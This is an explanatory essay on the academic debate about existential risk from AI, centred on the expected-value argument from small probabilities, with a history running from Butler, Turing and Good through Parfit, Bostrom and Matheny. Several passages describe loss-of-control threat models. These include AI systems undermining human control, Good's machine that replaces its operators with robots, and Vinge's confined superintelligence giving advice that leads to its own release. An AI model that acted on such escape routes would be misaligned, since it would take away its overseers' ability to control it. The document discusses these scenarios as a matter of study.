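# Existential Risk from AI: The Academic Debate and the Argument from Small Probabilities

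## What the small-probability argument says

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, bring about human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists and forecasters disagree about how likely that is, and some think it close to impossible. Much of the debate concerns the argument that even a small chance deserves serious attention, because so much would be lost. People reason this way about house fires and reactor accidents with little controversy, but they disagree about whether, and how far, the same reasoning applies to the end of humanity.

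### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or severe loss of well-being on a global scale, from which recovery may be possible. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that wars and plagues have already caused destruction on that scale. Vold and Harris, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), follow Bostrom in separating the two by scope (how many people are affected, including later generations) and severity (how badly they are affected). An existential catastrophe is extreme in both scope and severity because it affects all or almost all future generations and either kills people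 or leaves their lives drastically worse for good.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives two reasons not to define the term simply as human extinction. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is premature extinction. Second, some outcomes would be about as bad without killing everyone. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Under an act of December 2022, the U.S. Code uses a narrower definition, limiting "existential risk" to human extinction and using "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm civilisation worldwide or set it back.

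An estimate can change greatly depending on how catastrophe is defined. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war and about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The second figure is fifty times the first because humanity could recover from most such wars. Shulman and Thornley define "global catastrophe" as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

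AI could lead to a catastrophe of this size by several routes. Philosophers have written most about loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that nobody intended and people cannot regain control of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this would require systems with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. On evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. Another route is misuse, such as using AI to help design a pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an expert statement of April 2026 which warned that AI is lowering the expertise this requires. The damage could also build up slowly, without an attacker, as human institutions erode.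 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its loss-of-control scenarios a gradual process in which AI systems accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence. Some scholars call the abrupt catastrophes decisive and the slow ones accumulative. Vold and Harris think AI is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, for example by destroying the habitat people need, than through a system that kills everyone outright.

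### Expected value and the steps of the argument

The argument usually relies on expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In symbols, if an action can have outcomes 1 to *n*, with probabilities *p* and values *v*, then

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

A ticket in a 1,000-ticket raffle with a single £5,000 prize has an expected value of £5, although no ticket pays £5. Losses work the same way. If a house worth £300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the owner's expected loss is £300, and a device that halves the chance is worth £150 a year to an owner who goes by expected value. Most owners who buy one will never have a fire, but few would say they wasted their money. Decision theory is the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and its orthodox version recommends the option with the highest expected value. Greaves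 uses expected value for that reason, and adds that readers who favour a different decision theory can substitute its measure.

With that in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The loss would be immense.
2. The probability of the loss is not negligible.
3. People can do something to lower that probability.
4. Therefore the risk deserves serious attention, even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

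The argument also needs a principle that lets the size of a loss make up for its improbability, because the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises alone. Expected value is one such principle. It is very strong because it allows this trade-off without limit, so a loss a million times larger makes up for a probability a million times smaller. A safety engineer who plans for a 1 in 10,000 accident needs only a much weaker principle. Some of the sharpest disagreements in the later literature are about this unstated step.

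"Not negligible" also needs a definition. A small probability here is one between roughly one in a million and a few per cent, the range in which insurers and safety engineers already work. A tiny probability is far lower, such as one in a trillion. People who defend the premise often start from the difficulty of being certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Someone who is 99.9% sure that no catastrophe will happen still gives it a one in a thousand chance, which is well inside the small range.

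Being unable to rule out a catastrophe gives the premise some support, but less than it may seem. It does not establish how probable the catastrophe is, and the same reasoning would apply to a great many imagined disasters. Shulman and Thornley argue, more usefully, that the estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low threshold. This makes the premise easier to defend than any particular forecast, provided there is some positive reason to think the risk exceeds that threshold.

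"Serious attention" can also mean several things. It might mean only that the risk deserves study: governments and universities should pay people to work out whether the danger is real, test systems for dangerous capabilities, and plan for failure. It might mean that the risk belongs among humanity's top priorities, which Greaves says is "plausibly" true. Or it might mean that the risk deserves priority over everything else, so that money should keep moving out of poverty relief and medicine as long as this reduces the risk any further. The four lines above support the call for study fairly directly, because study costs little compared with what is at stake. They cannot support absolute priority without a comparison with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. The case for study therefore survives a rebuttal of the claim to absolute priority, but it does not by itself show that anyone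 should cut a malaria budget.

### Ordinary and astronomical stakes

How large the loss would be depends on whom one counts. The ordinary-stakes argument includes only people now alive or soon to be born, while the astronomical-stakes argument also includes the very many people who could live in the far future if humanity avoids extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, was considering the whole future when he wrote that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

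The expected number of lives saved is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of lives at stake. The table below gives this number for the 8 billion people alive today and for a future of a trillion lives, an arbitrary figure chosen for illustration.

| Reduction in the risk | 8 billion lives at stake | 1 trillion lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 million |
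| 1 in a billion | 8 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 1 |

When the stakes are ordinary, a tiny reduction in risk has almost no expected benefit, so the argument doesn't recommend anything expensive to achieve it, but when the stakes are astronomical, it still does. Assuming a larger future would extend that recommendation to the even smaller reductions further down the table. The worry about tiny probabilities therefore applies mainly to the astronomical version.

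Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but they think the case for this should rest on ordinary stakes rather than astronomical ones, for two reasons. First, the astronomical version assumes that the absence of later generations would in itself be an enormous moral loss, and plenty of voters do not accept that premise. Second, given other plausible claims, a government that based its policy on this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Neither reason shows that the astronomical version is false. A philosopher could hold that future lives matter enormously and still agree that a democratic government cannot budget on that basis.

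### Three probabilities

Three different probabilities come up in the debate, and people on both sides sometimes cite one where another is relevant. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if a given actor does nothing more. It is close to "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The difference-making probability is the probability that a given action prevents the catastrophe. The third is the probability that the future will be very large if humanity survives, which matters only to the astronomical-stakes argument.

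Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that some effort lowers its probability by one in 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000

The effort saves 80,000 lives in expectation whatever the baseline is. If the baseline was 1%, the effort lowers it to 0.999%, and expected deaths fall from 80,000,000 to 79,920,000. If it was 50%, the effort lowers it to 49.999%, and expected deaths fall from 4,000,000,000 to 3,999,920,000. So an optimist who puts the baseline at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% can place the same value on this effort.

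The baseline risk still matters because it limits how much an action can achieve. A risk of one in a million cannot fall by one in 100,000. The baseline also determines the size of the reduction when an action removes a share of the risk rather than a fixed amount. A safety technique that would prevent one in every thousand catastrophes lowers a 1% risk by one in 100,000 and a 50% risk by one in 2,000. The second reduction saves 4 million lives in expectation. Whether real safety work removes a share or a fixed amount is an empirical question. A higher baseline could well mean a smaller reduction, because a given technique may rarely help in a world where catastrophe is very likely.

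Even when the baseline is high, a given person may have little chance of making a difference. Suppose 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one in 1,000. On average, each accounts for a reduction of one in 10 million, or 800 lives in expectation. A researcher might put the baseline at 10%, which is far from tiny, and still know that her own career will almost certainly not be what saves the world. A critic who uses her case to dismiss AI risk as a one-in-10-million chance has mistaken her difference-making probability for the baseline. She makes the reverse mistake if she cites the 10% as the chance that her own work makes the difference.

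Counting the lives in a very large future requires multiplying by a second probability. Suppose the same effort has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and survival has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a future of a trillion lives. The chance that the effort prevents the catastrophe and secures that future is one in 100 million, so the expected gain is 10,000 lives. That is an eighth of the expected gain for people alive today. The far future dominates the sum only if it is large enough, and probable enough, to make up for both small probabilities. Surviving this century would not guarantee such a future, because people would have to survive every later century as well.

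### Where the critics object

Critics dispute different steps of the argument, and an objection to one step can leave the others unaffected. Some deny that the loss would be as immense as defenders claim. Greaves lists several grounds for doubting that premature extinction would be an enormous loss, or even bad. On some "person-affecting" views in ethics, which tie the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people, it is unclear how bad it would be for future people never to exist. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as a loss, and some writers hold that humans do so much harm to other species that an early end would be a net good. Other critics accept that future lives matter but expect far fewer of them than defenders do. The person-affecting objection and the doubt about numbers weaken the case for astronomical stakes much more than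 the case for ordinary ones, since the death of 8 billion people is terrible on nearly any moral view.

A second group of critics disputes the probability. The *International AI Safety Report* records that some experts think catastrophic loss of control is implausible, either because AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a common reason for expecting trouble, the thesis that AI systems with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire the same things, such as resources and power. The paper adds that such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Forecasting sceptics argue instead that nobody is in a position to estimate the probability. Vold and Harris concede much of this. They assess the arguments without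 putting numbers on them because an existential catastrophe has no precedent, which makes judgements of its likelihood subjective and hard to check against evidence.

Others doubt that people can usefully lower the risk, or that doing so requires special attention to AI takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one argument for the second doubt. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, that there is good reason to reduce the relevant frailties anyway, and that there is therefore little need to spend significant resources on superintelligence scenarios. The paper says the final step is open to debate. That step does look weak, because a general reason to make people more careful may not produce the particular technical work that a loss of control would require.

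Decision theorists can accept all three premises and still reject the unstated principle that connects them to the conclusion. An effort that saves 80,000 lives in expectation changes nothing in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, and some hold that a rational person may give very improbable benefits less weight than an expected-value calculation would, or ignore them. They point to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an implausible promise of a vast reward seems to oblige an expected-value maximiser to pay, and to fanaticism, the view that any modest, certain good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. How far this objection weakens the argument about AI depends on which probability is tiny.

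The political critics mostly dispute the conclusion. They argue that attention and money are limited, and that talk of extinction draws both away from harms AI is already causing, which benefits the companies that build it. Someone can agree with them and still believe the risk is real, because their objection is about which other concerns the risk should displace and who gets to decide.

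## Early warnings and the stakes of extinction, 1863 to 2001

For most of the twentieth century, warnings about machines and discussion of how bad human extinction would be developed largely separately. Mathematicians and computer scientists gave most of the warnings, usually as asides in other work. The ethics of extinction grew out of fear of nuclear weapons.

### Warnings about machines

Accounts of early warnings usually begin with Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He gave no probability because he professed no doubt that machines would eventually become supreme. He proposed destroying every machine immediately.

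Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Butler's letter under existential risk. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, rather than to go extinct. He thought people would be "probably better off" that way, since the machines would need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. That outcome is an existential catastrophe only if comfortable domestication is a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

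Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave two talks in 1951 about machines surpassing people. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) told BBC listeners that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", meaning remote in time. Nobody expected pigs or rats to supersede humanity for millions of years, he said, but the machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand. In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said more bluntly that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control at some stage, but he didn't propose doing anything about it in either talk.

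Turing did answer the most common reason for not worrying, which is that a machine can do only what people order it to do. He agreed but pointed out that people can give an order without knowing what will follow from it. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), based his own warning on the same point. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Because such machines act faster than people can follow, people may realise too late that they should have switched one off, even if the switch works perfectly. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight by playing war games. If the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy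 that destroyed the country.

Wiener gave no probability, and wrote only that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". He advised anyone starting a machine they could not interrupt to be quite sure first that its purpose was the one they wanted. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Samuel was right about the will, but a badly chosen score is enough to make Wiener's war machine dangerous without one.

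In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a short argument for how machines might far surpass human intelligence.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
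4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The fourth step of his argument is the weakest, because even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement might be small or slow. Later critics have concentrated on this point.

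The proviso about docility is the only part of the passage that suggests danger, and people often leave it out, as the documentary maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on this danger, ends its quotation just before the proviso. Barrat adds that people also forget the paper's opening claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. In 1965, then, Good saw the risk of extinction as a reason to build the machine soon. He later changed his mind, and in autobiographical notes of 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

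Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but he gave no probability that the machine would not be docile. He had written earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". The wiki article *History of AI Risk Thought* is therefore wrong to date the first explicit statement of the risk to a paper Good wrote in 1970.

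The 1970 paper is also important because it nearly makes the small-probability argument. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider it. He proposed an association for the purpose and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In his version, however, the small chance is that the machine comes early, and the stakes include the benefits. Good also doubted that people could rely on the off switch, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

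In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, without saying how likely it was. He argued that confinement would not work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years, by its own clock, to think up helpful advice that would also lead to its release. Vinge expected bans to fail as well, since whoever ignored them would gain an advantage. He recommended research on using computers to amplify human intelligence, which he thought was a safer way to reach superhuman intelligence.

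### Why no research programme followed

Nobody seems to have founded Good's association. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden and colleagues (2023), describes the ideas of this period as purely speculative, with neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. That is probably the main reason nobody acted on Good's proposal. A reader convinced by Good in 1965 had no ultraintelligent machine to test and no mathematical account of what such a machine would try to do. Researchers could have studied Wiener's problem of badly chosen scores on the draughts program itself, but Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, had declared the worry confused.

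Disappointed funders cut their support for AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and a machine cleverer than any person came to seem a distant problem. The early warnings also lacked a convincing remedy. Butler's was absurd, perhaps deliberately, and Vinge thought the obvious ones would fail.

These writers also said very little about how much humanity stood to lose. Good came closest in his 1970 paper, where he imagined machines carrying on after humanity had died out. He reckoned that if the machines were not conscious, their society would have zero utility. He thought that was better than the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, but he did not count the people who would never be born.

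### How bad extinction would be

In 1942, physicists had to seriously consider what chance of ending the world was acceptable. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a group at Berkeley to work on the design of an atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They found that at any temperature the air would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions produced, so the reaction would die out. They also called their argument complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and asked for further work.

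Accounts differ about what probability would have stopped the project. Arthur Compton, the physicist to whom Oppenheimer took the problem, wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that nobody must ever make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a 1959 magazine article, wrote that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976, saying that there had never been such a probability because ignition was impossible.

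Whoever was right, the reported threshold of a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to 6,900 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. The Second World War killed several times that number on an average day. A planner who counted only people then alive, and who believed that the bomb would shorten the war by a single day, could have accepted the risk.

The sum is very different if it includes people not yet born. The journalist Jonathan Schell included them in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argued that nobody could be sure a nuclear war would end the species, but that the stake was in effect infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. This is the most extreme form of the small-probability argument, and it is almost useless for deciding which danger to deal with first. If the stakes are infinite, a one in a trillion chance of extinction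 counts for as much as an even chance.

The astronomer Carl Sagan used a finite number. He and his colleagues had just calculated that smoke from burning cities might darken and chill the planet, an effect they called nuclear winter, and this made extinction seem possible where earlier estimates had stopped at several hundred million deaths. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), Sagan supposed that the population stayed where it was, at roughly 5 billion, that people lived for about 100 years, and that humanity lasted ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. The number of people still to come would then be

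5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion

Sagan wrote that, by this measure, extinction was a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. He did not say how probable extinction was. He also counted a person who is never born as a loss on the same scale as a person who dies, which many people would reject. Anyone who accepts his count would have to reconsider Compton's reported threshold, because a three-in-a-million chance of losing 500 trillion lives is an expected loss of 1.5 billion.

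### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the comparison that later writers rely on, in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked his readers to consider three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

A war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and extinction is worse than that war. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the first, and they are right if only deaths count. In a world of 5 billion, the war kills 4.95 billion people, and extinction kills only 50 million more.

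Parfit believed that the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater". He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Almost all of civilised history may still be to come if 50 million people survive and rebuild, but all of that future is lost if nobody survives.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him, for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would count the lost happiness of everyone who might have lived. Others see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would think extinction so bad because humanity's highest achievements probably lie in the future. This second reason does not depend on adding up possible people, so a reader who rejects Sagan's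 arithmetic can still accept Parfit's ranking.

The ranking assumes that survivors of the 99% war would have a fair chance of recovering. If they were bound to die out within a century, that war would only be a slower extinction. The ranking also assumes that the future they built would be good on the whole, and that the loss of future lives or achievements counts for something. Someone who thinks that only harm to existing people matters would reject this last assumption, and would still consider the first difference greater.

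Parfit's comparison can be used to weigh a small chance of extinction against other dangers, but because he gave no probabilities, it doesn't settle what anyone should give up to avoid that chance. If extinction would prevent 500 trillion future lives, as Sagan estimated, a one in a million chance of it means an expected loss of 500 million lives, which is about as bad as a one in ten chance of the 99% war. Someone who counted only the people killed would find the one in ten chance of war almost 100,000 times worse.

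### Leslie and Joy

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie's book on human extinction, *The End of the World* (1996), surveyed dangers including nuclear war, disease, physics experiments and the replacement of people by intelligent machines. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70%. That figure was a personal judgement, but the book also defended a general reason for pessimism, the doomsday argument, which Leslie credited to the physicist Brandon Carter.

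The doomsday argument treats a person's place in the order of human births as if it were a random draw. Suppose that about 60 billion people have been born so far, and that there will be either 200 billion people in all of history or 200 trillion. Someone starts out giving the short history a probability of only 1%. The chance of drawing any particular place among the first 200 billion is a thousand times higher if the history is short, so by Bayes's rule the probability of the short history rises to

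(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 91%

Many philosophers reject the assumption that one's birth is like a random draw, and the dispute continues. If the argument is sound, it complicates reasoning like Sagan's, because it makes early extinction more probable but also lowers the probability of the vast future that made extinction so serious. Leslie thought the argument was a reason to try harder to reduce the risks.

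Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reported in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, that Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more. Joy gave no probability of his own. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. He added that intelligent robots might replace humanity. Joy also retold the story of the burning atmosphere, but said the physicists had calculated the risk as three in a million, whereas Buck had reported that figure as the limit Compton would accept.

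Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, with verification like that used for nuclear and biological weapons. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied the same year that he had projected the technologies forward but ignored how society would regulate, resist and redirect them. Their reply weakens Joy's forecast more than his case for precautions, since regulation and resistance are precautions too. Neither side asked how much a given reduction in the risk would be worth. Bostrom's 2002 paper addressed both that question and the danger from machines.

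## The expected-value case for reducing existential risk, 2002 to 2013

In 2002 Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, connected the warnings about machines with the ethics of extinction. *Existential Risks* cites Vinge on superhuman intelligence, Joy on self-replicating technologies and Leslie on human extinction, and treats the dangers they described as one class. Over the next eleven years, Bostrom and a few others tried to work out the value of making such dangers slightly less likely.

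### Existential risk as a category

Bostrom thought existential risks needed their own study because humanity could not recover from a first mistake, and so could not learn to handle them by trial and error as it had with dangers such as poisonous foods and car accidents. Governments also have little incentive to act alone, because lowering the risk is a global public good and countries that contribute nothing benefit as much as those that do.

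Because Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a comfortable society that never developed advanced technology would count as an existential disaster. Readers who don't share his hopes for a "posthuman" civilisation of technologically enhanced beings may reject that part of the definition and still take the danger of extinction just as seriously.

Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. In this sense, the first atomic bomb test was an existential risk even if, as Bethe complained, igniting the atmosphere had always been impossible, because the physicists had to decide before they could be sure.

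The paper divides existential disasters into four classes.

| Class | What happens | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | A sudden disaster ends intelligent life | A superintelligence with mistaken goals kills everyone |
| Crunch | People survive but never reach a posthuman civilisation | A misguided world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a sliver of what was possible | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values |
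| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition among machine minds drives out every unproductive activity |

Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He worried about a mistake in setting the superintelligence's goals. A superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is the same problem as Wiener's badly chosen score, but in a machine with far more power to act on it. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would lose a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability.

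He nevertheless wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people manage other dangers, especially nanotechnology, and because he thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself eventually. The second reason is insufficient, because timing matters a good deal if extra years of preparation would make the first superintelligence safer.

Bostrom considered it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster, from any cause and with no time limit, below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion, and it is not an estimate for AI specifically. He added that even a probability of around 1% would merit "very serious attention because of how much is at stake". This is nearly the modern form of the small-probability argument, although 1% is still within the range of probabilities that insurers deal with.

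### Maxipok

The paper also proposes a rule of thumb for people acting on behalf of humanity as a whole. Bostrom called it maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose that every okay outcome has about the same value, *V*, and that every disaster is worth roughly nothing by comparison. An action that gives humanity a probability *p* of an okay outcome then has an expected value of

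*p* × *V*

Since *V* is the same whatever anyone does, the action with the highest *p* also has the highest expected value.

The maxipok rule can go wrong when okay outcomes differ in value. For example, humanity might have an 80% chance of an okay outcome with value *V*. A safety policy would raise the chance to 81%, while a programme of political reform would leave it at 80% but make any okay future 10% better. The safety policy yields an expected value of 0.81*V* and the reform yields 0.88*V*, yet maxipok recommends the safety policy. Bostrom did not claim that the rule always holds, and he acknowledged other moral goals.

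He was more willing than most later writers to draw conclusions about international politics from the size of the stakes. If a state insisted on developing a technology that was very likely to cause catastrophe, he argued, other states might have to use force against it first, whatever its sovereign rights. He meant this as a last resort, but it shows that the prospect of a very large loss can appear to justify even preemptive force, and that the decision then depends heavily on who estimates the probability.

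### Lives lost to delay

*Existential Risks* asserts that an enormous amount is at stake but does not estimate how much. Bostrom (2003) made an estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, although he began by asking how much humanity loses for each year it delays settling space.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros).
2. A very advanced civilisation could build a computer around each star that performs about 10⁴² operations a second.
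3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds.
4. All the stars together could support 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each of these minds lives for a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, he also supposes that each star could support 10 billion biological humans, which still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

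A utilitarian would seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Bostrom argued that this is the wrong conclusion, because delay wastes only a small part of the future and extinction wastes all of it. Suppose a civilisation spread across the supercluster would last for *L* years. A delay of *T* years loses a fraction *T*/*L* of its value, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of it. The two are equal when

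*T* = 0.01 × *L*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization that settles space would last one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Nobody alive can plausibly delay or hasten the settlement of space by more than decades, so even a slight effect on the risk matters more than any effect they could have on the timing.

This comparison does not depend on the number of lives. Someone who thinks 10³⁸ is absurd can still accept that safety matters more than speed, provided that the future would be very long and that a year of it counts the same whenever it comes. Bostrom says that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting of future goods. That may be true, but at a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay costs about 1% of the total, so reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only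 about one year.

Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter morally. On this view, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. He placed this loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it a very important concern but not one that dominates all others.

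Bostrom then argued that the stakes might be astronomical even for these people. If medicine or machine intelligence advanced fast enough, some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled universe, and he thought it unwarranted to give this a probability below about 1%. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to want speed as well as safety, because people will die of old age in the meantime. But Bostrom supports the 1% figure mainly by arguing that technological forecasts are unreliable, which doesn't establish a minimum probability.

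In the original paper, "astronomical waste" meant the loss from delays in expanding into space. Later writers often use the term for what humanity would lose by never expanding at all, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

### The price of preventing extinction

The American judge Richard Posner made a case for prevention that does not depend on the far future. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he tried to put a price on humanity, valuing each life at $2 million, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* reports his formula that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability.

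Asteroids show how the formula works. In 2001 a British task force put the yearly chance of an impact that would kill at least 1.5 billion people at one in 250,000. At Posner's price the deaths would cost $3,000 trillion, so the expected loss is

$3,000 trillion ÷ 250,000 = $12 billion a year

The United States was spending about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids, so Posner had good grounds for calling the effort inadequate. But his formula overstates the value of a defence that removes only part of the risk, because it uses the baseline risk instead of the reduction in risk. If it is worth paying $12 billion a year to remove the whole risk, a programme that removes a tenth of it is worth at most $1.2 billion a year.

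John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, made the same kind of argument to Congress in 2013, after a small asteroid broke up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. He said that the odds are small, but the possible consequences are so large that "it makes sense to take the risk seriously".

The health economist Jason Matheny included future generations in his estimate. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he asked what it would cost to save a year of life by defending the Earth against asteroids large enough to kill everyone. He assumed that:

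- the chance of such an impact this century is one in a million;
- a defence costing $20 billion would halve it;
- humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did;
- the population would stay at 10 billion.

The future then contains 10 billion × 1.6 million = 16 quadrillion years of life (1.6 × 10¹⁶). Halving a one-in-a-million risk lowers it by one in 2 million, so the defence saves 8 billion years of life in expectation, at a cost of

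$20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50 for each year of life

Very few medical treatments are nearly as cheap. Matheny also calculated that if humanity were certain to die out in 1,000 years anyway, the cost would rise to $4,000 per year of life, which is still good value by the standards of rich countries. His case therefore does not depend on a future of millions of years, let alone 10³⁸ minds.

Matheny's estimate for asteroid defense depends on counting people who are not yet born. Asteroids are also an unusually easy case, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike and engineers have some idea how to deflect one. Newberry later built directly on the estimate in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, but described the plan being costed as hypothetical. In 2007, nobody could have supplied values for Matheny's four assumptions in the case of AI, least of all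 the cost of halving the risk.
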